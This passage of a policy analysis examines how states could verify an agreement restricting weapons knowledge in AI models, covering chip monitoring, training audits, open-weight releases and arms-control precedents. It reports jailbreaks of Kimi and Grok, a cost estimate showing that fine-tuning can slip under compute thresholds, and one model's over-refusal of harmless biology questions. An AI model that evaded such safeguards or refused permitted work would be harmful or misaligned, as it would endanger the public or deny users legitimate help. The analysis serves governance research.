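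*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that what a developer declares is accurate and within the rules, and that the developer has declared everything. The second task means looking for hidden data centres and for hidden work in known ones. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weaker check, so thorough checks on declared models achieve little if undeclared ones are easy to hide.

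*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) had earlier listed ten methods, grouped by how much cooperation they need. A state can use satellites, customs records and informants without another state's consent. It needs consent to inspect a data centre or a developer's offices, and it needs rules on chip design before chips can report their own location or use. Wasil and colleagues chose all ten methods to find large unauthorised data centres and training runs, but a model with weapons knowledge can come from a much smaller run.

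The main mechanisms differ a lot in how ready they are and how far they intrude.

| Mechanism | What it can show | Readiness | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | Whether two copies of a model are identical | Available now | Very low |
| Rerunning samples of the training | Whether the declared data and code produced the model | Works in research, but a developer might fake the records | High, unless it happens in a sealed facility |
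| Chip register and data-centre inspection | How many chips there are, and where | Available now | High |
| Security features in chips | Which code, data and model a chip used | Probably years away against a hostile state | Low once the right chips are installed |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether chips did roughly what their operator declared | Needs development | Moderate |
| Intelligence gathering | Hidden sites and projects | In use now | Needs no permission |
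| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Available now | Moderate to high |

### Matching the tested model to the one in use

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody can work out the weights from the string. At the test, both sides record the model's fingerprint. Later, an inspector picks a server at random, runs the program on the model stored there and compares the result with the recorded fingerprint. This check costs almost nothing and doesn't reveal anything about the model.

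However, the file on the server may not be the one that answers customers. To check, an inspector could rerun a random sample of customers' questions with the tested weights on a trusted machine. The answers should match those the customers received, but chips do not always produce exactly the same output twice, so the comparison needs some tolerance, and a slightly altered model might pass. Alternatively, the chip itself could sign a certificate that a particular model produced a particular answer. Baker and colleagues report that a limited version of this already exists as open-source software.

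Developers also update their models often, and each update changes the fingerprint, so somebody has to decide which updates are large enough to need another test. If a state has promised safeguards, inspectors would need to fingerprint the filters too, because the fingerprint of the weights does not cover them.

Fingerprints do not help inspectors find hidden copies of a model. An inspector can only fingerprint a file that someone hands over, and a copy with one altered weight would not match the original's fingerprint.

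### Checking the training data

To prove what data went into a model, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training. As training proceeds, it hands over fingerprints of the saved weights and of the data used between saves, so it cannot rewrite the record later. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved weights on the declared data, and checks that the result is close to the next saved version. Researchers call this proof of learning or proof of training. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake records of training that never happened, and that catching the fakes takes further tests.

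Once inspectors trust that the declared data are the data used to train the model, they can use a classifier to search them for dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* showed that this takes fairly little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes a similar review of training data for an agreement that limits AI research, and mentions restricting which subjects the data cover as one possible rule.

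The developer will not want a rival to take its data, so this work would need jointly guarded computers, as would testing with secret questions. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply and operate the computers, while the developer's side controls the room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave.

Random checks are much more likely to catch big lies about training than small ones. Suppose a developer divides its training into 10,000 intervals and an inspector reruns 100 of them. If the developer lied about 1,000 intervals, the chance that the inspector misses all of them is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. If it lied about a single interval, the inspector has a 1% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the inspector would have to rerun 95% of the training.

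Baker and colleagues consider it feasible to verify a rule that covers 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers 100%, because a developer could break that rule with very little computing. A ban on dangerous biology in the training data would have to cover all of it, so their methods may not be able to verify such a ban.

### Counting chips, and the MIRI draft agreement

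Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed agreement drafted so far, builds on this fact for a different purpose. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops anyone from building AI far more capable than people. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, fear that such an AI would cause human extinction.

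The draft by Scher and colleagues limits all training, whatever the model is learning. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations (individual calculations) and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, after they review all the code and data. Below 10^22, anyone could train freely. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit operations instead.

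Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. It would also submit a register of these chips with their locations and serial numbers, update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any of the chips. Inspectors would also monitor the chip factories so that new chips were registered immediately. If inspectors could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

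Inspectors need no new technology to visit a data centre, count its chips, compare their serial numbers with the register and look for tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes such visits as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A less intrusive check, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists as novel, measures how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server whose location is known. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the server. The timing check works only for chips inspectors already know about.

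*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that such a regime would fail first at finding unknown data centres. It cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. In a separate search that covered only large sites, Epoch AI found the facilities that house 15% of the chips. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 chips are easy to find and 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. Wasil and colleagues point out that a state can also hide a site by building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water or putting it inside a power station.

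Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the MIRI draft and the Oxford Martin School's 2025 report *Verification for International AI Governance*, which proposes combining inspectors, cameras, monitoring devices, chip tracking, satellites and interviews. They found that the proposals overlap heavily and focus more on stopping the misuse of monitored chips than on finding unmonitored ones.

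The MIRI draft also limits inspections in ways that would matter a lot in a weapons agreement. A country that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours if every member of the governing council agrees. The only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft also gives inspectors less physical access to facilities that are sensitive for national security, where a state would most likely keep a model for weapons work.

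### Monitoring what the chips do

Counting chips shows how much training a country could do, but not what it trained. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could fill this gap, three technical and three that rely on people. They think each layer could eventually check compliance largely by itself, so a country that cheated would have to evade all six.

One technical method uses security features inside the chips. With secure boot, a chip starts only with an approved version of its basic software, which can record everything the chip does. The chip then signs a certificate that it produced a particular model from particular code and data, and an inspector checks the certificate without seeing the data.

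The same features might stop a model from leaving the monitored chips. The developer would encrypt the weights so that only monitored chips could read them, making a stolen or secretly copied file useless elsewhere. Baker and colleagues mention this only briefly, but it is the closest to a technical solution to hidden copies. It could not help with a model that had already existed in readable form on ordinary chips, which includes every model on the market today.

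Chip security has a poor record. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in similar Intel and AMD security features in 2024. Under an agreement, the attacker could be a government that holds the chips and has years to work on them. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues, relying on an earlier estimate, think it would take two to five years to develop good security against a capable state that feared getting caught.

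The other two technical layers use separate devices, which engineers can design for security and attach to chips already in use. Network taps record a random sample of the data passing between servers, and sensors measure things like power use. Inspectors compare these records with the work the operator declared. If the chips used more electricity than the declared work required, or the work took suspiciously long, the operator probably used some of the computing for something else.

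Each side would suspect the devices of spying, so Baker and colleagues recommend simple, published designs that both sides can examine, and physical scans to check that nobody has added anything to a device. They also list much unfinished research, including how to work out from a tap's records what the chips were running.

### Informants, interviews and intelligence

A state could learn of a hidden model from someone who helped build it. Whistleblower schemes need little technology and could start soon. Wasil and colleagues cite the one run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million. The MIRI draft would have countries offer asylum to informants and their families and cancel any contract that forbade informants to speak.

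A determined government can keep its staff from contacting anyone abroad. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, which would give every employee a chance to talk without seeking out an inspector. Interviewers can also compare accounts and follow up on inconsistencies. How well whistleblowing or interviews work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

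Human sources have exposed secret weapons programmes before. Defectors revealed the Soviet biological programme, and an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, an example Wasil and colleagues give in their study of earlier security agreements. International inspectors then went to Iran and found violations.

These methods suit large projects best. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. A foreign intelligence agency could keep track of many of them. But Scher and colleagues put the number of people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions. Some of those people could fine-tune a model that someone else built.

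Intelligence agencies would look for hidden models whether or not an agreement mentioned intelligence gathering. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the first few American-Soviet nuclear treaties relied only on remote methods such as satellites and radar for verification. Satellites cannot photograph a file, so to find a hidden model an agency would have to recruit an insider or break into the computers. An agency that can break in to look for a model may well be able to steal it. Under the MIRI draft, countries promise not to obstruct certain methods, including cyber methods used in line with international law. The United States and China might find that promise hard to accept.

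The most intrusive proposal is probably the best suited to finding small training jobs. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues for putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read, but not change, internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, and they could question staff. Companies already keep most of these records, and inspectors could use AI agents to search them. The essay is about slowing AI progress in general, but it notes that inspectors could see directly which subjects a company's later training covered. They could check for virology in the same way.

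Each side's inspectors would see almost everything the other's companies know. AI Frontiers counters that states can already steal most of it. Even if that is true, a government might accept such exposure to prevent an uncontrolled race towards superintelligence but refuse it for a narrower agreement on weapons knowledge. Inspectors in a company's offices also could not see what a military laboratory was doing with its own copy of the model.

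### A fine-tuning run that chip counting cannot see

The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where "parameters" includes only the weights that are active for a given token. Each active weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more when the software works out how to adjust the weight.

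DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, close to Scher and colleagues' figure of 3 × 10^24. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in ordinary training, so a single chip would need about 260 years. Developers therefore use thousands of chips at once, which makes a training run on this scale hard to hide.

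Now suppose a government has a model with 50 billion active parameters that passed every test because its developer had filtered the training data. Its scientists want to put the missing biology back. They use 300 million tokens, the most that O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore what they had filtered out. The cost is

6 × 50 billion × 300 million = 9 × 10^19 operations.

At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, one chip would take 225,000 seconds, or about 60 hours. A model of this size would not fit in one chip's memory during ordinary fine-tuning, so the scientists would use several. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would do the calculations in about four hours if they had enough memory for the whole model. The chips would draw about 16 kilowatts, less than a fast charger for an electric car.

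The job takes less than a hundredth of the 10^22 operations at which monitoring starts under the MIRI draft, and about 1/37,000 of the operations used to train DeepSeek-V3. A larger model might need far more text than O'Brien and colleagues used. But even 100 times as much, or 30 billion tokens, would take 9 × 10^21 operations. That is still below the threshold, and the 16 chips could finish in little more than two weeks.

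Lowering the threshold does not help much. It would have to drop more than a hundredfold to catch the 300-million-token job, and inspectors would then be responsible for a great many university laboratories and small companies. They would also have to know about groups of chips far smaller than those Scher and colleagues already expect to be hard to find.

The scientists could also use a declared data centre. One with 1,000 chips provides about 2.2 million chip-hours in three months. Even if power sensors could account for 99% of that, which would be very good, the unexplained 1% would be enough for about 350 such jobs. Baker and colleagues say that their methods are for work that uses thousands of chips for months, and that small jobs could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. They think chip security features and network taps might do better because these record what the chips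 are running, but only on chips that have them.

This gap is tolerable for MIRI's purpose. Scher and colleagues want to stop the creation of models more capable than any that exist, which at present takes an enormous amount of computing. They accept that people will go on using models whose weights are already public, and try to prevent only large modifications. They worry that the gap will grow, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. An agreement on weapons knowledge has the problem from the start, because the dangerous step is teaching an existing model one more subject, which already takes little computing.

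### How well each promise could be verified

Of the four promises the states might make, a promise to put safeguards on public models is the easiest to check. It covers only what the public can use, so the states do not need to find hidden models or count chips. Each government can read the other's regulations and send test questions through ordinary-looking accounts, if necessary from third countries, since some American companies bar customers in China. Baker and colleagues caution that a dishonest company might recognise the testers and give them special treatment. The company would have to do this reliably for accounts it had no particular reason to suspect, and some of its other customers would probably notice that the safeguards were missing.

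A ban on releasing models that test above a set threshold is harder to verify but still feasible. Inspectors would test the model before release, record its fingerprint and later check that customers were getting the same model. Most of the tools exist, though linking the fingerprint to the answers customers receive needs more work. A public release is also hard to conceal, but lending a strong model to an ally or a few companies would be much easier to hide, and the other side would depend on informants and intelligence to detect it.

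If research on chip security and training records goes well, states could partly verify the removal of weapons capabilities from all models in a few years. A state could then show that its large declared models were trained on filtered data, but not that nobody had fine-tuned one of them afterwards on a few unmonitored chips. This partial check would help somewhat against terrorists, but very little against a state weapons programme.

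A promise not to use AI to develop weapons is about purpose, which none of the technical methods can measure. The other side would have to rely on defectors, intercepted messages and laboratory inspections, as it does now for biological weapons.

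## What happens with published weights and countries outside the agreement?

If a company sells access to a model that breaks an agreement, its government can order the company to switch off the servers. Once a company has published the weights, people in many countries have copies and no government can recall them. Those copies run without the developer's filters and monitoring, and users can fine-tune away the refusals. China's Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In its full report on the model, the US testing centre CAISI warns that people who run such models themselves can get around the safeguards, however robust they are.

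The largest models are hard to run at home. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 18 H100 chips. Most users therefore rely on a hosting company, which can add filters. But a small group with some money can rent that many chips and run the model without filters.

However, models with published weights are the easiest for a rival to test. American testers can download a Chinese model, fine-tune it and put classified questions to it on their own machines, without China seeing the questions or handing over anything unpublished. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after its release. Testers had less freedom with Kimi K3, which they examined before its weights were out. TechInformed reports that they ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. But testers can only use published weights after the release,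 when a bad result can no longer stop anyone from getting the model.

### How far behind the open models are

For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. This gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and by this measure it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

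The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The French company Mistral also published the weights of a very large model, Large 4, in October. So an agreement would have to address open weights from outside China as well.

Other measures mostly give a larger gap. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be more accurate. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

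None of these figures is specific to weapons. The closest comparison comes from the non-profit SaferAI, which tested models on biology and hacking tasks. It put GLM-5.2 a few months behind two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### What tests of Chinese models found

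The largest comparison of refusals comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 542 biology questions to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each. Models should refuse 398 of the questions when a member of the public asks, and answer the other 144, which are harmless. Three smaller models voted on whether each response substantively answered the question.

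| Model | Developer | Dangerous questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic (US) | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI (US) | 47.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 33.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | Under 30% |
| Three Mistral models | Mistral (France) | 9% to 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | 5.6% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B did best among the open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was so cautious that it answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98%.

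These scores measure how readily a model answers, and give little indication of how useful its answers are. Marshall and colleagues counted wrong answers as answers, and did not try to trick the models into answering.

The scores also depend heavily on the test. Applied Scientific found that Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of biology prompts, including 91% of the harmless ones, which is almost the opposite of SecureBio's result. The two tests used different questions, and the hosting company may also have affected the results. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3 in August 2026, warns that some of its figures on refusals and knowledge reflect the host's filter as well as the model.

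The best public evidence on K3's dangerous capabilities concerns hacking. NIST reports that the model scored 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, and TechInformed reports 24% for GLM-5.2. On 41 tasks involving part of Google's Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. It reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for American models. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting these attacks.

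Evidence on biology is thinner. SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its dual-use biology tasks. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026) reports that security researchers also got past Kimi's limits on biological weapons. ChinaTalk considers leading Chinese models comparable with Western ones on tests of dual-use biology, but with much weaker safeguards. Western models score highly on such tests, and a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's written tests. But the Boston trial showed that written tests are a poor guide to what a novice could do in a laboratory, and no comparable trial has measured uplift from a Chinese model.

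Marshall and colleagues also checked whether a user could get more dangerous questions answered by trying several models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 questions, and a group of six permissive models answered 388. One capable, permissive model is therefore nearly as useful to an attacker as many. An agreement that missed one developer could lose most of its effect once that developer's models were capable enough.

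### How long an agreement would delay a capability

Suppose the United States and China agree to keep some weapons capability out of published weights, and the best developer elsewhere is *m* months behind their best developers. The agreement then delays public access to that capability by about *m* months, unless the outsiders join or something stops them from catching up.

The three-month gap between Kimi and Claude is the wrong value for *m*, because the United States and China would both be inside the agreement. For example, a closed American model might first have the capability in month 0, with safeguards that keep the public from using it. At present rates, a Chinese company would publish weights with the same capability in month 3 and an American company in month 6. Raschka gives no figure for developers in other countries, so this example assumes that the best of them needs until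 month 9.

| Who keeps the capability out of published weights | When anyone can first download it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 3 | None |
| The United States alone | Month 3 | None |
| China alone | Month 6 | 3 months |
| Both | Month 9 | 6 months |

On these assumptions, American restrictions on open weights achieve nothing unless China adopts them too, and restrictions by both countries cause twice the delay of Chinese restrictions alone.

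How far behind an outsider is depends partly on its computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. If an outsider has half the leaders' computing power and adds none, it would need 12 × ln 2 / ln 3, or about seven and a half, months to reach their current level of ability through better methods alone. With a ninth of their computing power, it would need two years. Restricting chip sales to outsiders would therefore lengthen the delay, although they would resent it. The delay might also be longer for weapons knowledge than for general ability, because outsiders often train their models on the answers of stronger ones, and they could not learn about weapons this way from models that refused to discuss them.

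The delay applies to each new capability, so the public would stay about *m* months behind where it would otherwise have been. But an agreement doesn't affect models that are already released, so people will still be able to get whatever help Kimi K3.1 Pro can give after the two countries sign.

A six-month delay before attackers can download an equivalent model is useful if defenders use the time to prepare. In computer security, they could use the restricted model to find and fix flaws. Biological defences take longer. Governments could improve disease surveillance, stock protective equipment, begin work on vaccines and require DNA companies to screen orders, but few of these would be complete in six months. The US Senate's screening bill has been pending since February 2026. But even partial preparation could be worth a lot. ChinaTalk puts the cost of COVID-19 to the American economy at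 about $26 billion a day at its peak. At that rate, getting a vaccine one week sooner would have saved roughly $180 billion.

The delay would also give the two countries time to bring others in, and without that a two-party agreement only postpones the problem.

### What the agreement could require of open models

The most direct rule would require a capability test before anyone publishes a model's weights. This should be easier to arrange than a test of a closed model, because a company that plans to publish its weights in a month loses only a head start by giving them to foreign testers now. A company with a closed model would risk its main asset by sharing its weights.

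Choosing what to compare the model with is difficult. Meta tested its open-weight Code World Model on chemistry and biology before release and, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), found it no better than similar open models. Moonshot has a looser standard for hacking. ChinaTechNews.com reports that the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Applied to biology, this standard would let a company publish weights with any ability a closed model already had, even if safeguards had kept that ability from the public. Meta's comparison has the same loophole as the sample clause, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A fixed limit on capabilities would avoid both problems.

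Alternatively, the agreement could require filtered training data for open models only. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, supports leaving the most dual-use abilities out of widely available models and giving vetted researchers access to them. Marshall and colleagues would remove only the narrowest and most dangerous material from the training data. As the fine-tuning experiments showed, filtering makes the knowledge harder to restore, but not impossible. For biological design tools, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, doubt that filtering alone is enough. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI coding assistants are lowering the skill needed to undo it. This rule would still be a real obstacle for amateurs, and it would leave closed models useful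 to vaccine researchers.

Staged access has a precedent in China. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company used the time for safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Two weeks is enough to fix some software but far too short to prepare biological defences. To allow time for those, a developer would have to keep the weights private for much longer and offer the model through a website. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's survey of AI and biology, NTI (2026), notes that a growing number of companies already sell biological design services this way, but warns that limiting access can make it harder for outsiders to see what the models can do.

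A test before release looks the most useful of these measures, and developers would normally pass it by filtering. A waiting period would add the most where defenders could act quickly.

### Bringing in Europe, India and Russia

Europe should be the easiest to bring into the agreement. The EU's AI Act has placed obligations on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, so the EU could add a release test to its existing rules. Europe's participation would also matter a great deal, because the French company Mistral publishes the weights of large models, and its models refused very few of the dangerous questions SecureBio asked them.

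India would probably want something in return for joining. It has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers unfair because the treaty accepts the nuclear weapons of five states and forbids them to everyone else. India would probably make the same complaint about an AI agreement in which two countries kept dangerous models for their own laboratories and asked others not to publish any. Offering India access to chips, and giving vetted Indian scientists access to restricted models, might help persuade it to join.

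Russia would be harder to bring into an agreement. The other parties would have little reason to trust it, and Western controls already limit its supply of chips, so threatening further restrictions would put less pressure on it. Russian developers are unlikely to build the most advanced models, but a company in Russia, or in any other country with a few data centres, could host or modify models that others had withdrawn. A developer could also move abroad to escape the rules, so members would need to apply them to companies they host, fund or supply with chips, as well as those registered at home.

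There is some support for starting with the two largest powers, the United States and China. Goldsmith argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that the danger from open models remains largely neglected, although both countries have an interest in reducing it. NTI, an American organisation, and CACDA, a Chinese one, have jointly called for more international cooperation against the misuse of biology by non-state actors, a problem they say no country can manage alone.

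### Objections from supporters of open models

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues for owning AI models rather than renting them. A broadcaster in northern New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with no commercial market, and East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Neither could rent what they need from a large company. They don't need help with pandemic viruses, so a narrow filter would barely affect them. The filter would have to be made carefully, because cassava diseases are close to the agricultural pathogens that SecureBio includes among its dangerous subjects.

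Open models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and that its chief, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defenses. His objection is stronger for biology, where defenders cannot send everyone a software update. Vaccine designers do need capable models, but they are few enough that vetting them is at least possible.

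Another objection is that closed models are not safe either. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, or general methods of defeating a model's safeguards, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These findings are a good reason to test the safeguards of closed models under the same agreement. Flaws in published models are still harder to fix, because a company can repair a model on its own servers but not the copies that others have downloaded.

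The hardest objection to answer is that a release test gives whoever writes and runs it some control over the technology. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, asks who should have that control. Closed developers also have a commercial interest in strict rules for open ones. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with strong hacking skills just after Z.ai launched one. Using government testers and a published limit that covers only weapons would reduce the danger of abuse. But an American company could still sell a model above the limit with safeguards, while a Chinese company whose business depends on publishing weights would have to remove the capability or keep the model private. Beijing could reasonably ask for something in exchange, such as outside tests of the safeguards on American closed models.

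## Would rival states keep such an agreement?

Almost every government has promised not to make biological or chemical weapons, and most have promised not to build nuclear ones. Their record on those promises is probably the best guide to whether they would keep one about AI models.

### The record of three treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention has 190 members, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then broke it for years with a secret programme. In the 1990s the members began negotiating a protocol to add legally binding checks, but the United States refused to support the result in 2001, and the talks stopped. Fluegel (2025) says in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the convention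 now works essentially as a gentleman's agreement.

Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, is more positive. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. It is hard to know how much it deserves, because many governments might have avoided such unpredictable weapons without it.

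The members have been trying to strengthen the convention again since 2022. By the end of August 2026, their working group had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of a draft report, and its last five days of talks begin on 7 December. The delegations still disagree about whether any future verification could be legally binding. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that they also disagree about exports, with some wanting easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes and others wanting to keep their right to refuse exports. An AI agreement that reserved the strongest models for approved scientists would run into the same dispute.

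The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stricter. Its 193 members declare relevant stocks and plants, and inspectors visit them. A member that suspects another can also request a challenge inspection. Wasil and colleagues say this can start 12 hours after notification and that the accused state cannot refuse it. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. Inspectors helped to establish this, but the other members responded within the treaty by suspending some of Syria's rights.

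For nuclear weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects countries that have promised not to build them. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone. After inspectors confirmed Iran's violations, years of sanctions and negotiation led to a 2015 deal in which Iran limited its nuclear work and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018. Inspectors reported that Iran kept complying at first, but it complied less as American sanctions intensified. Since any party may abandon an agreement, including one that isn't being inspected, Beijing would have to consider whether the next American president would keep an agreement on AI.

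None of these inspectors checks whether the United States or China has nuclear weapons, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts that both do. The closest precedent for two rivals inspecting each other's arsenals is the START treaties between Washington and Moscow. Those inspections worked for many years, but Russia halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the warhead limits, but neither could then properly check the other's compliance. An AI agreement between the United States and China could collapse in the same way over Taiwan or trade, even if neither had cheated.

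### Whether the treaties already cover help from AI

| Treaty | Checks on members | Serious breach | Whom members may not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Voluntary reports only | Soviet Union | Other states and international organisations |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declarations and inspections | Syria | Anyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspections in states without nuclear weapons | Iran | States without nuclear weapons |

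All three treaties forbid some kinds of help with weapons, but the wording differs. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, says members may not help "anyone" to make or acquire biological weapons. The treaty itself is narrower, since it forbids transferring the weapons to anyone, but forbids assistance only to states, groups of states and international organisations. Another article requires each member to prevent the development of biological weapons on its own territory. Neither rule would cover a Chinese model that helped a terrorist in Europe make biological weapons there.

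*Article I* of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers help to terrorists as well as to states, because members promise never to help "anyone", "in any way", to do what the treaty bans. A lawyer could argue that a government breaks this promise if it knowingly lets a company publish a model that gives dangerous help. The government would answer that the company, not the state, published the model, and that the model is a general-purpose tool. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers to help other states get the bomb, but does not mention terrorists.

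In November 2025, NTI published two papers that reach opposite conclusions about the Biological Weapons Convention. *The INTENT Framework* argues that the convention already covers AI-designed pathogens and chatbots that make weapons easier to build, because coverage depends on the purpose, not the technology used. *Redefining Biological Weapons* argues that new technology, including AI, is outpacing the convention's definition of a weapon.

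*The INTENT Framework* seems right about a government that uses AI to make a weapon, since doing so would clearly break the convention. But a developer that publishes a capable model usually has no hostile purpose, so a rule based on purpose does not restrict it. The weakest of the four promises states might make is not to use AI to develop the weapons. The existing treaties therefore contain most of that promise and none of the other three.

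### Trump's offer of AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". The proposal was a surprise because the United States had resisted verification since 2001. Russia called it "brilliant", and the Nuclear Threat Initiative welcomed the attention from a head of state.

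The offer concerned using AI to check on laboratories, not restricting AI models, and it came with little detail. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by an observer who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, reports that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on it and that the White House published no plan. The American delegation submitted no working paper to the talks in Geneva that December. Instead it held a lunchtime event, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help countries fill in their reports, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification again in his last paragraph, but didn't connect it to AI. In August 2026, American delegates were among those who questioned the words "legally-binding" in the draft on verification.

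Fluegel had hoped other governments would treat the speech as a political opportunity, whatever its technical merits. Fluegel warned that the opportunity was already fading in December 2025, and it now seems to have passed.

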